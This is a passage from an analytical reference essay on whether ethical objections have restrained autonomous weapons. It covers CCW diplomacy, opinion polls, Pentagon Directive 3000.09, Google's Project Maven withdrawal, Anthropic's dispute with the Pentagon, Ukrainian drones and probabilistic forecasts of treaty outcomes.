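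Israel, Belarus and North Korea joined those two countries in voting against the October resolution. Israel has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. China abstained. It has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover little that any army wants. Under its definition, for example, such a weapon must be impossible to switch off and must change its own behaviour in unexpected ways.

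France, Germany, Italy and Spain signed the joint paper of November 2025, stating their view that the draft was a sufficient basis for completing the experts' mandate (United Nations, 2025). They therefore favoured moving forward, though not necessarily the strict bans that campaigners want. Britain resisted a treaty for years, but it was not among the five countries that voted no in October.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its highest count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST makes a weaker claim, describing the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The count is also 65 lower than the number of states that voted for the October resolution. Much of the difference is probably due to the word "instrument", which lets a government vote for negotiations without promising to be bound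 by the result.

### What the public thinks

Campaigners often cite opinion polls, partly to support arguments based on the Martens clause. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war, and 55 per cent opposed it. In late 2020 Ipsos polled almost 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the campaign. Ipsos told them that autonomous weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the day, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

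The survey company Dynata carried out the newest multi-country poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 94 per cent of people polled in Britain wanted governments to agree a treaty to control AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany. Løvold gives neither the sample size nor the exact question. As he describes it, the result shows less than it seems to, because "control" could mean anything from a ban to a safety standard and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to it.

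Experiments have found more support for autonomous weapons when people are given a military reason to have them. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, published two in 2016. Americans became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. He concluded that earlier polls had measured opinion "in a vacuum".

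Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024) tested the three objections on a large sample of Americans. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than human-controlled ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity led people to oppose the weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos respondents who chose the moral line as their reason. Perhaps people agree with the moral statement when a pollster offers it, but give more weight to accidents when they judge a specific strike.

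Public opposition is therefore real, but it is weak in roughly the same way as opposition to nuclear strikes. Many objectors would probably change their minds if their government could plausibly say that the enemy has these weapons or that they will save its soldiers. However, most of these experiments used Americans, so they may be a poor guide to Germany, where even armed drones took ten years to get through parliament.

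### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

Several founders of the campaign had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that this experience misled the founders. A mine is an object that a treaty can define and an inspector can count, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon with a sensor and a computer. The earlier campaigns could also show photographs of people maimed by the weapons, and could argue that the weapons were indiscriminate by nature. That argument would not apply to a machine that learns to tell soldiers from civilians.

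Rosert and Sauer therefore wanted campaigners to rely less on distinction and more on dignity, and to ask for a duty to keep humans in control of force instead of a ban on a type of weapon. Campaigners had already begun to move this way. Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed banning weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and requiring humans to keep control over all the others.

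Their diagnosis is good, but the remedy has not worked so far. In Geneva the treaty's supporters eventually offered a text without a fixed legal status, and Russia still refused it, so a badly designed ban can't have been the main obstacle. Autonomous weapons look useful to the armies that can build them, while blinding lasers mostly did not. Their advice also has a drawback, because "meaningful human control" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas", and soldiers will disagree about how much control is meaningful. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would be clearer, though it would still leave open whether a tank with a crew inside counts as a permitted target.

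The advice to put dignity first is sensible if the aim is an argument that would hold even with better software. But it looks doubtful as a way to win over the public, given the 2024 experiment's results.

### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch gave up on the CCW in 2022. It complained that the members had no common purpose and no deadlines, that some threatened to shut observers out, and that the consensus rule let a few members block the rest. But in August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, said that the review conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. All the problems Human Rights Watch had described reappeared that November, and Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about such rules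 would have to look elsewhere.

Enough governments may be willing to do so. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 70 such parties. But many of these governments had spoken of negotiating within the CCW, and some may not want a treaty without the main military powers.

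Outside the CCW, willing governments could negotiate a treaty on their own, as with landmines and cluster munitions, or through the General Assembly, as with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either route could quickly produce real prohibitions. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, and the governments that opposed negotiations on autonomous weapons would presumably stay out of a treaty on them too. Japan argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if the countries with advanced technology took part, a serious objection from a country whose neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea.

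The mine ban influenced the United States, which had not joined, because its allies had and because anyone could see whether American troops were laying mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be less likely to have this effect. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the ground, so an army could break the treaty's rules without its allies or voters finding out.

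## Have objections changed which autonomous weapons are built and used?

Navies had autonomous weapons for more than thirty years before the campaign against them began in 2013. How armed forces treated these early weapons is a useful baseline, because hardly anyone objected to the technology then.

### Autonomy before the campaign

In 1980 the US Navy began fitting ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire by itself. A missile skimming the waves may come into view less than a minute before it hits, so the crew has almost no time to decide. Sailors turn the automatic mode on and can turn it off. About thirty countries eventually acquired weapons of this kind for ships, vehicles or bases. These weapons raised few moral questions because they are usually aimed at missiles and shells. Both the American and Japanese navies kept the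 Phalanx after a 1996 accident in which one on a Japanese destroyer shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target.

The Israeli Harpy is a drone that chooses its own targets, with no human supervising it once it is in the air. Israel sold it to several countries, including China. The United States protested in 2004, when Israel took back China's Harpies to work on them, because it worried that China might use them against Taiwan. It did not object to the drones choosing their own targets.

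The US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk, which entered service in the 1980s, could attack a Soviet ship more than 200 nautical miles away. The target would move during the half-hour flight, so the missile flew a search pattern and attacked a ship that its radar found. Officers worried that it might hit the wrong ship, such as a neutral merchant ship. That worry was partly ethical, but captains also had a practical reason not to waste an expensive missile. When the navy withdrew the missile in the early 1990s, never having fired it in combat, the Soviet fleet was also no longer much of a threat.

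Armed forces were more careful with weapons used on land, where civilians are more often nearby. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service from 2005, can search an area with its own radar and attack an armoured vehicle it finds there. In Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a person to control the attack, so British pilots could not use it. Britain added laser guidance to several hundred missiles so that aircrew could mark the exact target. But in 2011 British aircraft fired a salvo of the original type at a column of armoured vehicles in the Libyan desert.

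South Korea tested armed sentry robots on its border with North Korea in 2010. The robots could detect people without human help, but the military said a soldier would decide whether to shoot.

### Ethics, distrust or lack of need?

For about twenty years after withdrawing the anti-ship Tomahawk, the United States fielded no publicly known successor that searched as widely for its own targets. It had little need for one, because the insurgents it fought in Iraq and Afghanistan could not jam its drones, and a pilot could watch a house for hours before deciding to fire.

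American officers also had reasons to distrust automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. Investigators partly blamed the way crews relied on the highly automated system.

Some officials also had ethical objections. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life." Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, had made a similar promise in 2016, but he added that the United States might have to reconsider if its rivals gave machines more authority. His promise was conditional, like Fermi and Rabi's opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

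The United States was probably cautious in those years mostly because it did not need autonomous weapons. Officers disliked particular weapons because they distrusted the technology. Ethical objections are the hardest to separate from the other two reasons, because an officer who says a machine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is making both a moral and a technical argument.

### Directive 3000.09

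The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on "killer robots" only two days earlier, too late to have caused it. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the directive. Its stated purpose was mainly to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, which suggests that the drafters were more concerned about unreliable technology than about the dignity of the people killed.

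The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A person need not approve each strike. A commander who knows what a weapon will attack, where and for how long may have exercised enough judgement by launching it. American diplomats told the CCW in 2018 that the appropriate level could differ between weapons, kinds of fighting and even functions of the same weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

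Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 version of the directive, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries carry out these reviews. They consider whether the weapon is lawful, whether it has been tested under realistic conditions, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish the attack within the limits the commander set.

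Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The Pentagon does not publish the reviews, and it has not publicly named a weapon that the reviewers refused or changed. When it updated the directive in 2023, officials would not say whether any weapon had gone through the process. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

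The directive could still have delayed weapons without any being refused. People inside and outside the Pentagon often took it for a ban, and officials said in 2023 that they wanted to correct this. A programme manager who thought it was a ban, or who wanted to avoid the paperwork, could keep an operator in the design and call the weapon semi-autonomous. The weapon would then have done less on its own, and there would be no record of a rejection. But the manager might have kept the operator anyway, so the directive's effect is plausible but unproven.

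### The fight over definitions and the Senate's draft

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous determines whether senior officials must review it. A drone that may attack any truck in a given square mile generally needs review, but one that attacks only the truck its pilot selected is exempt. In July 2026 Just Security argued that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, and that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. A narrower definition could exempt many weapons from review without any change to the weapons themselves.

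The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precise in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic the system used to select targets;
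- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so the checks might not be thorough.

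Another clause would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." It would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The launch ban would require little change from the armed forces, since American policy already keeps people in control of nuclear launches.

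The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons. It therefore seeks to narrow how the United States uses these weapons without preventing them. The Republican majority accepted text based mostly on a Democratic bill, which suggests that human judgement has support in both parties. The House has its own version of the act, H.R. 8800, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, so the Senate's limits can become law only if both chambers accept them.

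The Senate draft also recommends a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The planners intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

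Despite the command's name, its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, and people may still pilot many of them remotely. Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated armoured French knights.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Engineers and companies have also objected to military AI by refusing to supply it. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software identify vehicles, people and buildings in drone footage, because analysts could not watch it all. Google took a contract that year. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also publicly promised not to develop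 AI for weapons.

Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Google said its software only flagged images for people to examine. The employees feared that better image recognition would lead to more killing by drones, and eventually to weapons that chose their own targets.

The Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sensors and helps officers choose targets. Google's original contract had reportedly been worth at least $9 million. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for its system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in 2025.

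Google's departure may have slowed the project while other companies took over, but there is no sign of a lasting delay. The protest probably encouraged the Pentagon to adopt ethical principles for AI in 2020, though these were general and did not rule out any weapon. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. That December, its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models.

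### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused a narrower set of uses than Google had. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

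These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its model, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, including the one on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This is a version of the objection that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. He also said that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, so his argument was not purely technical.

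Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said many of his other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened either to blacklist the company or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours later (Huamani 2026, *Judge*).

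Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the blacklisting on 26 March. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the company could not reach or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and noted that a Pentagon official had written to Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, that "we are very close here" on a contract.

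The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law, which covers a wider range of risks, and ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority said that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They reasoned that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

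Lin's ruling is more convincing about a model already in use, since the military tests each version before approving it. The appeals court had a better point about future versions, because a military that needs regular updates depends on the company that trains them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

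Neither case can decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for autonomous targeting. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." If Anthropic wins everything it asks for, the Pentagon can still buy a different model that lacks those limits.

There is no public evidence that the refusal stopped or delayed an autonomous weapon. The refusal led the Pentagon to order Claude removed from its systems within 180 days, which affected many uses that Anthropic was willing to allow. The blacklisting may also discourage other companies from setting limits. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

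The dispute may have had more effect in Congress. Several senators introduced bills on military AI within about four months of the blacklisting. Some covered both autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two subjects of Anthropic's limits. The timing suggests a connection, though interest in such rules predated the dispute.

### Jamming and the last 500 metres

Autonomous weapons have developed fastest in Ukraine. Many small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which send their pilots live video by radio and receive steering commands in return. A jammer near the target drowns these signals in noise. Hills, trees and buildings also block them as the drone descends, so pilots often lose the picture just before impact.

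Terminal guidance solves this by letting the drone finish the attack without a radio link. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watches a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew the drone towards a car and selected the car as the target. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and it followed the moving car by itself. Its onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone.

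A person chooses the target and the drone steers itself once it has locked on, so it is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But if jamming has cut the link, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack when a civilian walks up to the car. The software could also lose the car behind a tree and lock onto something else. Terminal guidance therefore still raises a weaker version of the objection from distinction.

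Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the American think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army could get the same number of hits with far fewer drones. A partial substitute is to connect the drone to its pilot by a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. The cable keeps a person in control until impact, but it is heavy, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly.

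Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who used to sell pet cameras and now runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the company's AI was very different from the kind that powers Claude. It is simple image recognition, running on a small computer inside the drone. An army does not need one of a few leading AI companies to make such a drone, so a supplier's refusal is an even weaker restraint here than it was in Washington.

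### Which drones choose their own targets?

Azhnyuk also said that this kind of software can choose a target without a person. His company's neural network, trained on hours of combat footage, can already recognise tanks, other vehicles and flying objects. To make such a drone an autonomous weapon, its makers would mainly have to let it act on what it recognises. His staff said they do not do this and that people select the targets.

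Others have reportedly gone further. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out a few attacks without an operator. Saker has a reason to advertise such an ability, and nobody has independently confirmed the attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. This is better evidence, because the agency had examined captured drones and identified the computer inside. But it comes from Russia's enemy, and it shows what the drone could do more clearly than what any drone did in a particular attack.

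There is good evidence that some drones fly themselves to a target a person chose, and moderately good evidence that Russia has fielded some that can select targets without a person. There is no reliable count of people killed by drones that can select targets this way. Figures for all drone strikes can't provide one, because they include drones that a pilot flew all the way to the target.

Ethical objections do not explain well why people still choose most targets. Azhnyuk told NPR that any tool can be used for good or bad, and he switched from pet products to weapons because Russia had invaded his country. A more practical reason is that both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and vehicles, so a drone that attacks any tank it finds may attack its own side. That reason will matter less as the software improves, or where no friendly troops are near. President Volodymyr Zelensky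 has warned the United Nations that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Which weapons did objections affect?

| Weapon or use | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and similar defensive guns | Unaffected | About thirty countries acquired them |
| Harpy | Unaffected | American objections concerned China |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Probably unaffected | The navy distrusted its targeting and lost its main enemy |
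| Brimstone | Narrowed | Britain required a person to control attacks in Afghanistan |
| South Korean sentry robots | Narrowed | The military said a soldier would decide to fire |
| American weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Possibly delayed or narrowed | No refusal is public |
| Project Maven | Unaffected, or briefly delayed | Palantir replaced Google and the system grew |
| Claude in autonomous weapons | Narrowed by contract until 2026 | No known weapon depended on it |
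| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Unaffected | Dozens of units use one model alone |

Ethical objections are not publicly known to have prevented any autonomous weapon. Leaders who want to decide for themselves whether to launch nuclear weapons have enough reason to forbid software from launching them, even without ethical objections, so that restriction is not a clear exception.

The two clearest cases of limiting a weapon's autonomy, the Brimstone and the sentry robots, involved weapons that might otherwise have killed the wrong people on land. Both countries also had an easy alternative, since British aircrew could mark a target with a laser and a South Korean soldier could watch the border through the robot's camera. A Ukrainian drone pilot who loses the video feed has no such alternative, unless the drone is connected by cable.

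## Will objections delay autonomous targeting from here?

Software can select targets for a ship's gun, a small drone or a nuclear missile, and armed forces have different reasons to want it in each. Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that states could agree to limit particular uses. The prospects for restraint therefore have to be judged separately for each use.

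### Four uses compared

The table covers four uses of autonomous targeting, coded on the six conditions from the comparison of fifteen cases. Restraint here means that a person must approve each strike. A question mark again means that the opposite coding would also be reasonable.

| Use | Low value or a substitute | Clear line | Enemy could reply in kind | Breaches visible | Few states needed | Not yet in general service | Conditions met |
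|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Terminal guidance against vehicles | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Attacks on people | No? | Yes? | Yes | No | No | Yes? | 3 |
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 |

Among the fifteen cases, those where restraint lasted met an average of 4.4 conditions, and the others met an average of 3.

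Missile defence scores badly, but this hardly matters because few people object to it. Even Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist who has long supported a ban on autonomous weapons, names the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome as necessary exceptions in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017).

Limits on terminal guidance are the least likely to succeed, because drones need it when jamming cuts off the pilot, and a fibre-optic cable is only a partial substitute. It is also hard to define what a limit would forbid. Suppose a pilot selects a truck, the drone loses it behind some trees, and the software locks onto another truck in the same column. The pilot approved an attack, but not on that truck. This could happen every day even in an army that requires people to select all targets.

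Autonomous attacks on people meet three conditions, two of them doubtfully. Soldiers in Ukraine often move on foot or by motorcycle, so an army whose drones could hunt only tanks and trucks would miss many targets. But software has trouble telling the two armies' infantrymen apart, which makes drones that hunt people less useful for now. The line between attacking vehicles and attacking people is fairly clear in most situations. Under a rule against autonomous attacks on people, a drone could attack a truck by itself, but if the driver jumped out and ran, a person would have to approve an attack on him. It is less clear what the rule would require for a soldier on a motorcycle.

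Weapons that can attack people without human approval may be closer to general service than the table suggests. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. "Autonomous guidance" may mean only navigation, so the raid does not prove software chose the targets. But analysts think Russia has been flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

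Countries are most likely to show restraint in automating nuclear launch. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike does not need software to speed up its retaliation. Wallach adds that a weapon's risk is the probability of an error multiplied by the error's consequences, so an error rate that an army might accept in a machine gun would be intolerable in a nuclear missile. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China and the United States affirmed the same principle in 2024. Russia has made no equivalent public promise.

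The danger is that a person keeps the final decision but depends on software for everything he knows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) warns that the barriers to integrating AI into nuclear command systems are falling significantly. An officer with a few minutes to judge a warning compiled by software may approve a launch without really deciding anything.

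### A software change that leaves no trace

None of the four uses meets the condition that other governments would soon notice a breach. Remote control and autonomous targeting can differ by a single step in the software. In a typical design, the software recognises a vehicle, marks it on the operator's screen and waits for the operator to press a button. A programmer can remove this human approval by changing a setting. The airframe, camera, computer and explosive stay the same, and the wreckage looks the same.

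Wallach writes that the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be "little more than a few lines of code or a switch." A government could remove the code before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

Nuclear inspectors have had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do. Researchers can examine a neural network's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

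Inspectors of autonomous weapons would have the narrower task of checking whether the drone waits for approval. They could probably do this if they had the software, but their finding would hold only until the next update. They would also learn what the drone can and cannot recognise, and so how to hide from it. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in earlier arms control.

CNA proposes that weapons record whether a person or the software made each decision to attack, because lethal autonomy otherwise "leaves no trace". Natalie Nunn, a lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, also recommends audit logs. Such records would help a government investigate its own troops, but an enemy would have to trust whoever kept them. Many attack drones destroy themselves, so the record would have to survive the explosion or reach the operator by radio first, which jamming would prevent in many of the cases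 that matter most.

Outsiders can still gather some evidence. They can take captured drones apart to find out what the software can do, as Ukrainian intelligence did with the Russian V2U. A fibre-optic strand found in a field suggests that a pilot was connected to the drone, but not that he approved the strike. If dozens of drones without cables hit moving targets while jamming blocked all radio, software must have done much of the guiding. Even then, the army could reply that its pilots had selected the targets before losing contact.

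This secrecy also weakens reciprocity. In 1939 each side could expect to find out quickly if the other used gas. An army that cannot tell whether enemy drones wait for approval may assume that they don't, and then stop requiring approval for its own.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, governments might tell each other how they test their weapons. That could prevent some accidents, but it would not restrain an army that had decided to target without human approval.

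### Lasers, mines and submarines

Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers is a poor model for banning autonomous weapons, though campaigners often cite it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before armies depend on it. Blinding lasers did little that other weapons could not do, and the ban let armies keep their rangefinders and other useful lasers. Autonomous weapons are useful and sometimes irreplaceable, and they were already in service when the campaign against them began.

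Wallach adds that blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines were relatively easy to define, and that investigators can prove their use afterwards. A doctor can examine a burned retina, but no wound shows whether a person approved the strike. Bruun similarly argues that autonomous weapons have no characteristic effect that is unlawful in itself. A treaty on them would have to regulate how people make decisions, perhaps for the first time in arms control.

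Nunn thinks states can still copy the laser ban if the new prohibition is just as narrow. They would ban systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulate other autonomous functions. She wants states to act before battlefield use becomes normal, because targeting practices spread through software, doctrine and procurement and are much harder to remove than a minefield, which an army can map and clear.

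Past treaties support Nunn's view that states could draft such a ban. India has argued that states must define autonomous weapons before regulating them, while Pakistan and Palestine say this is unnecessary because autonomy is a capability that armies can add to existing weapons. Bruun shows that earlier agreements prohibited particular functions, effects and uses as well as physical types of weapon. For example, states have regulated mines by what sets them off.

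The mine ban is arguably a closer precedent than the laser ban, since it forbids a device that attacks people without anyone deciding to attack them. Wallach calls anti-personnel mines the dumbest and most indiscriminate autonomous weapons. Mines stay in the ground where investigators can find them, which helps detect violations, but five countries bordering Russia still left the treaty once they felt threatened.

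A narrow ban also does not answer Crootof's point about usefulness. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but they would lose more by giving up autonomous attacks on people, because infantry are common targets for small drones. The laser protocol is therefore a useful model for writing a rule, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the military powers will accept it.

Defining "meaningful human control" would cause trouble too. Wallach wants the phrase to require a person's approval at the time of the attack. He imagines a walking robot carrying explosives to a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. His rule would require somebody to check the target again before the explosion. But the same rule might forbid many cruise missiles, which commanders have little or no ability to redirect after launch. States will insist on a definition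 that permits those missiles.

The rules on submarines are a more discouraging precedent, because a submarine had to give up its stealth to obey them. Similarly, a drone that must wait for approval has to let its target go if jamming has cut the link. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the limits on submarines and bombers collapsed once combatants found in wartime how hard they were to obey.

The comparison is inexact, because a submarine gave up its stealth every time it obeyed, whereas a drone with a working link loses little by waiting for approval. The wait will grow if each operator has to supervise more drones. If an operator needs fifteen seconds to check a target and twenty drones find targets at once, checking them all will take five minutes. The army could train more operators, but it wants autonomy partly so that it needs fewer people. A rule requiring approval would therefore be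 easy to obey in a small operation against insurgents but hard in a war like the one in Ukraine.

### The forecast

A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a small number of past cases into a rough probability. If restraint held in s out of n cases, the chance that it will hold in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Adding 1 and 2 keeps the estimate from reaching 0 or 1 when every past case went the same way.

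Restraint lasted at least three years in eight of the fifteen cases, which gives an estimate of (8 + 1)/(15 + 2) = 9/17, or 53 per cent. That is too high for attacks on people, because six of the eight successes involved weapons of low value. In the other nine cases the weapon was useful and hard to replace, though several of those classifications were doubtful. Restraint lasted in only two of the nine: gas in the Second World War, and nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam. This gives (2 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 3/11, or 27 per cent.

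If the test is a delay of one year instead of three, Germany's restraint with submarines in 1915–17 also counts as a success. That makes three successes out of nine, so the estimated chance of a one-year delay is (3 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 4/11, or 36 per cent.

Even 36 per cent is probably too high for an army at war. In all nine cases other governments could have noticed a breach, but they would mostly be unable to detect one involving autonomous targeting. The fifteen cases also leave out many unrecorded objections that failed.

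The ranges below are this reference's own estimates. They rest on few cases and a good deal of judgement.

| Event | Starting figure from past cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CCW members adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028 | 14% | 1–4% |
| States adopt a treaty outside the CCW by the end of 2030 | 50% | 20–40% |
| A treaty prohibition binds the United States, Russia or China by the end of 2030 | 6% | 1–4% |
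| By the end of 2030, objections have delayed by a year or more the fielding, by any of the ten biggest military spenders, of weapons that attack people without approval of each strike | 36% for a single military | 40–60% |
| The same delay in the United States, Russia or China | 36% for a single military | 10–20% |

The CCW has held five review conferences since its members adopted their last protocol in 2003, and none has added another. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14 per cent, that the next one will. The members could also adopt a protocol at an ordinary annual meeting, as they did in 2003. But the experts have only twenty days of meetings before they report in 2028, and Løvold points out that Russia and the United States can each veto a binding text, so one of them would probably have to change its policy almost at once for a protocol to pass.

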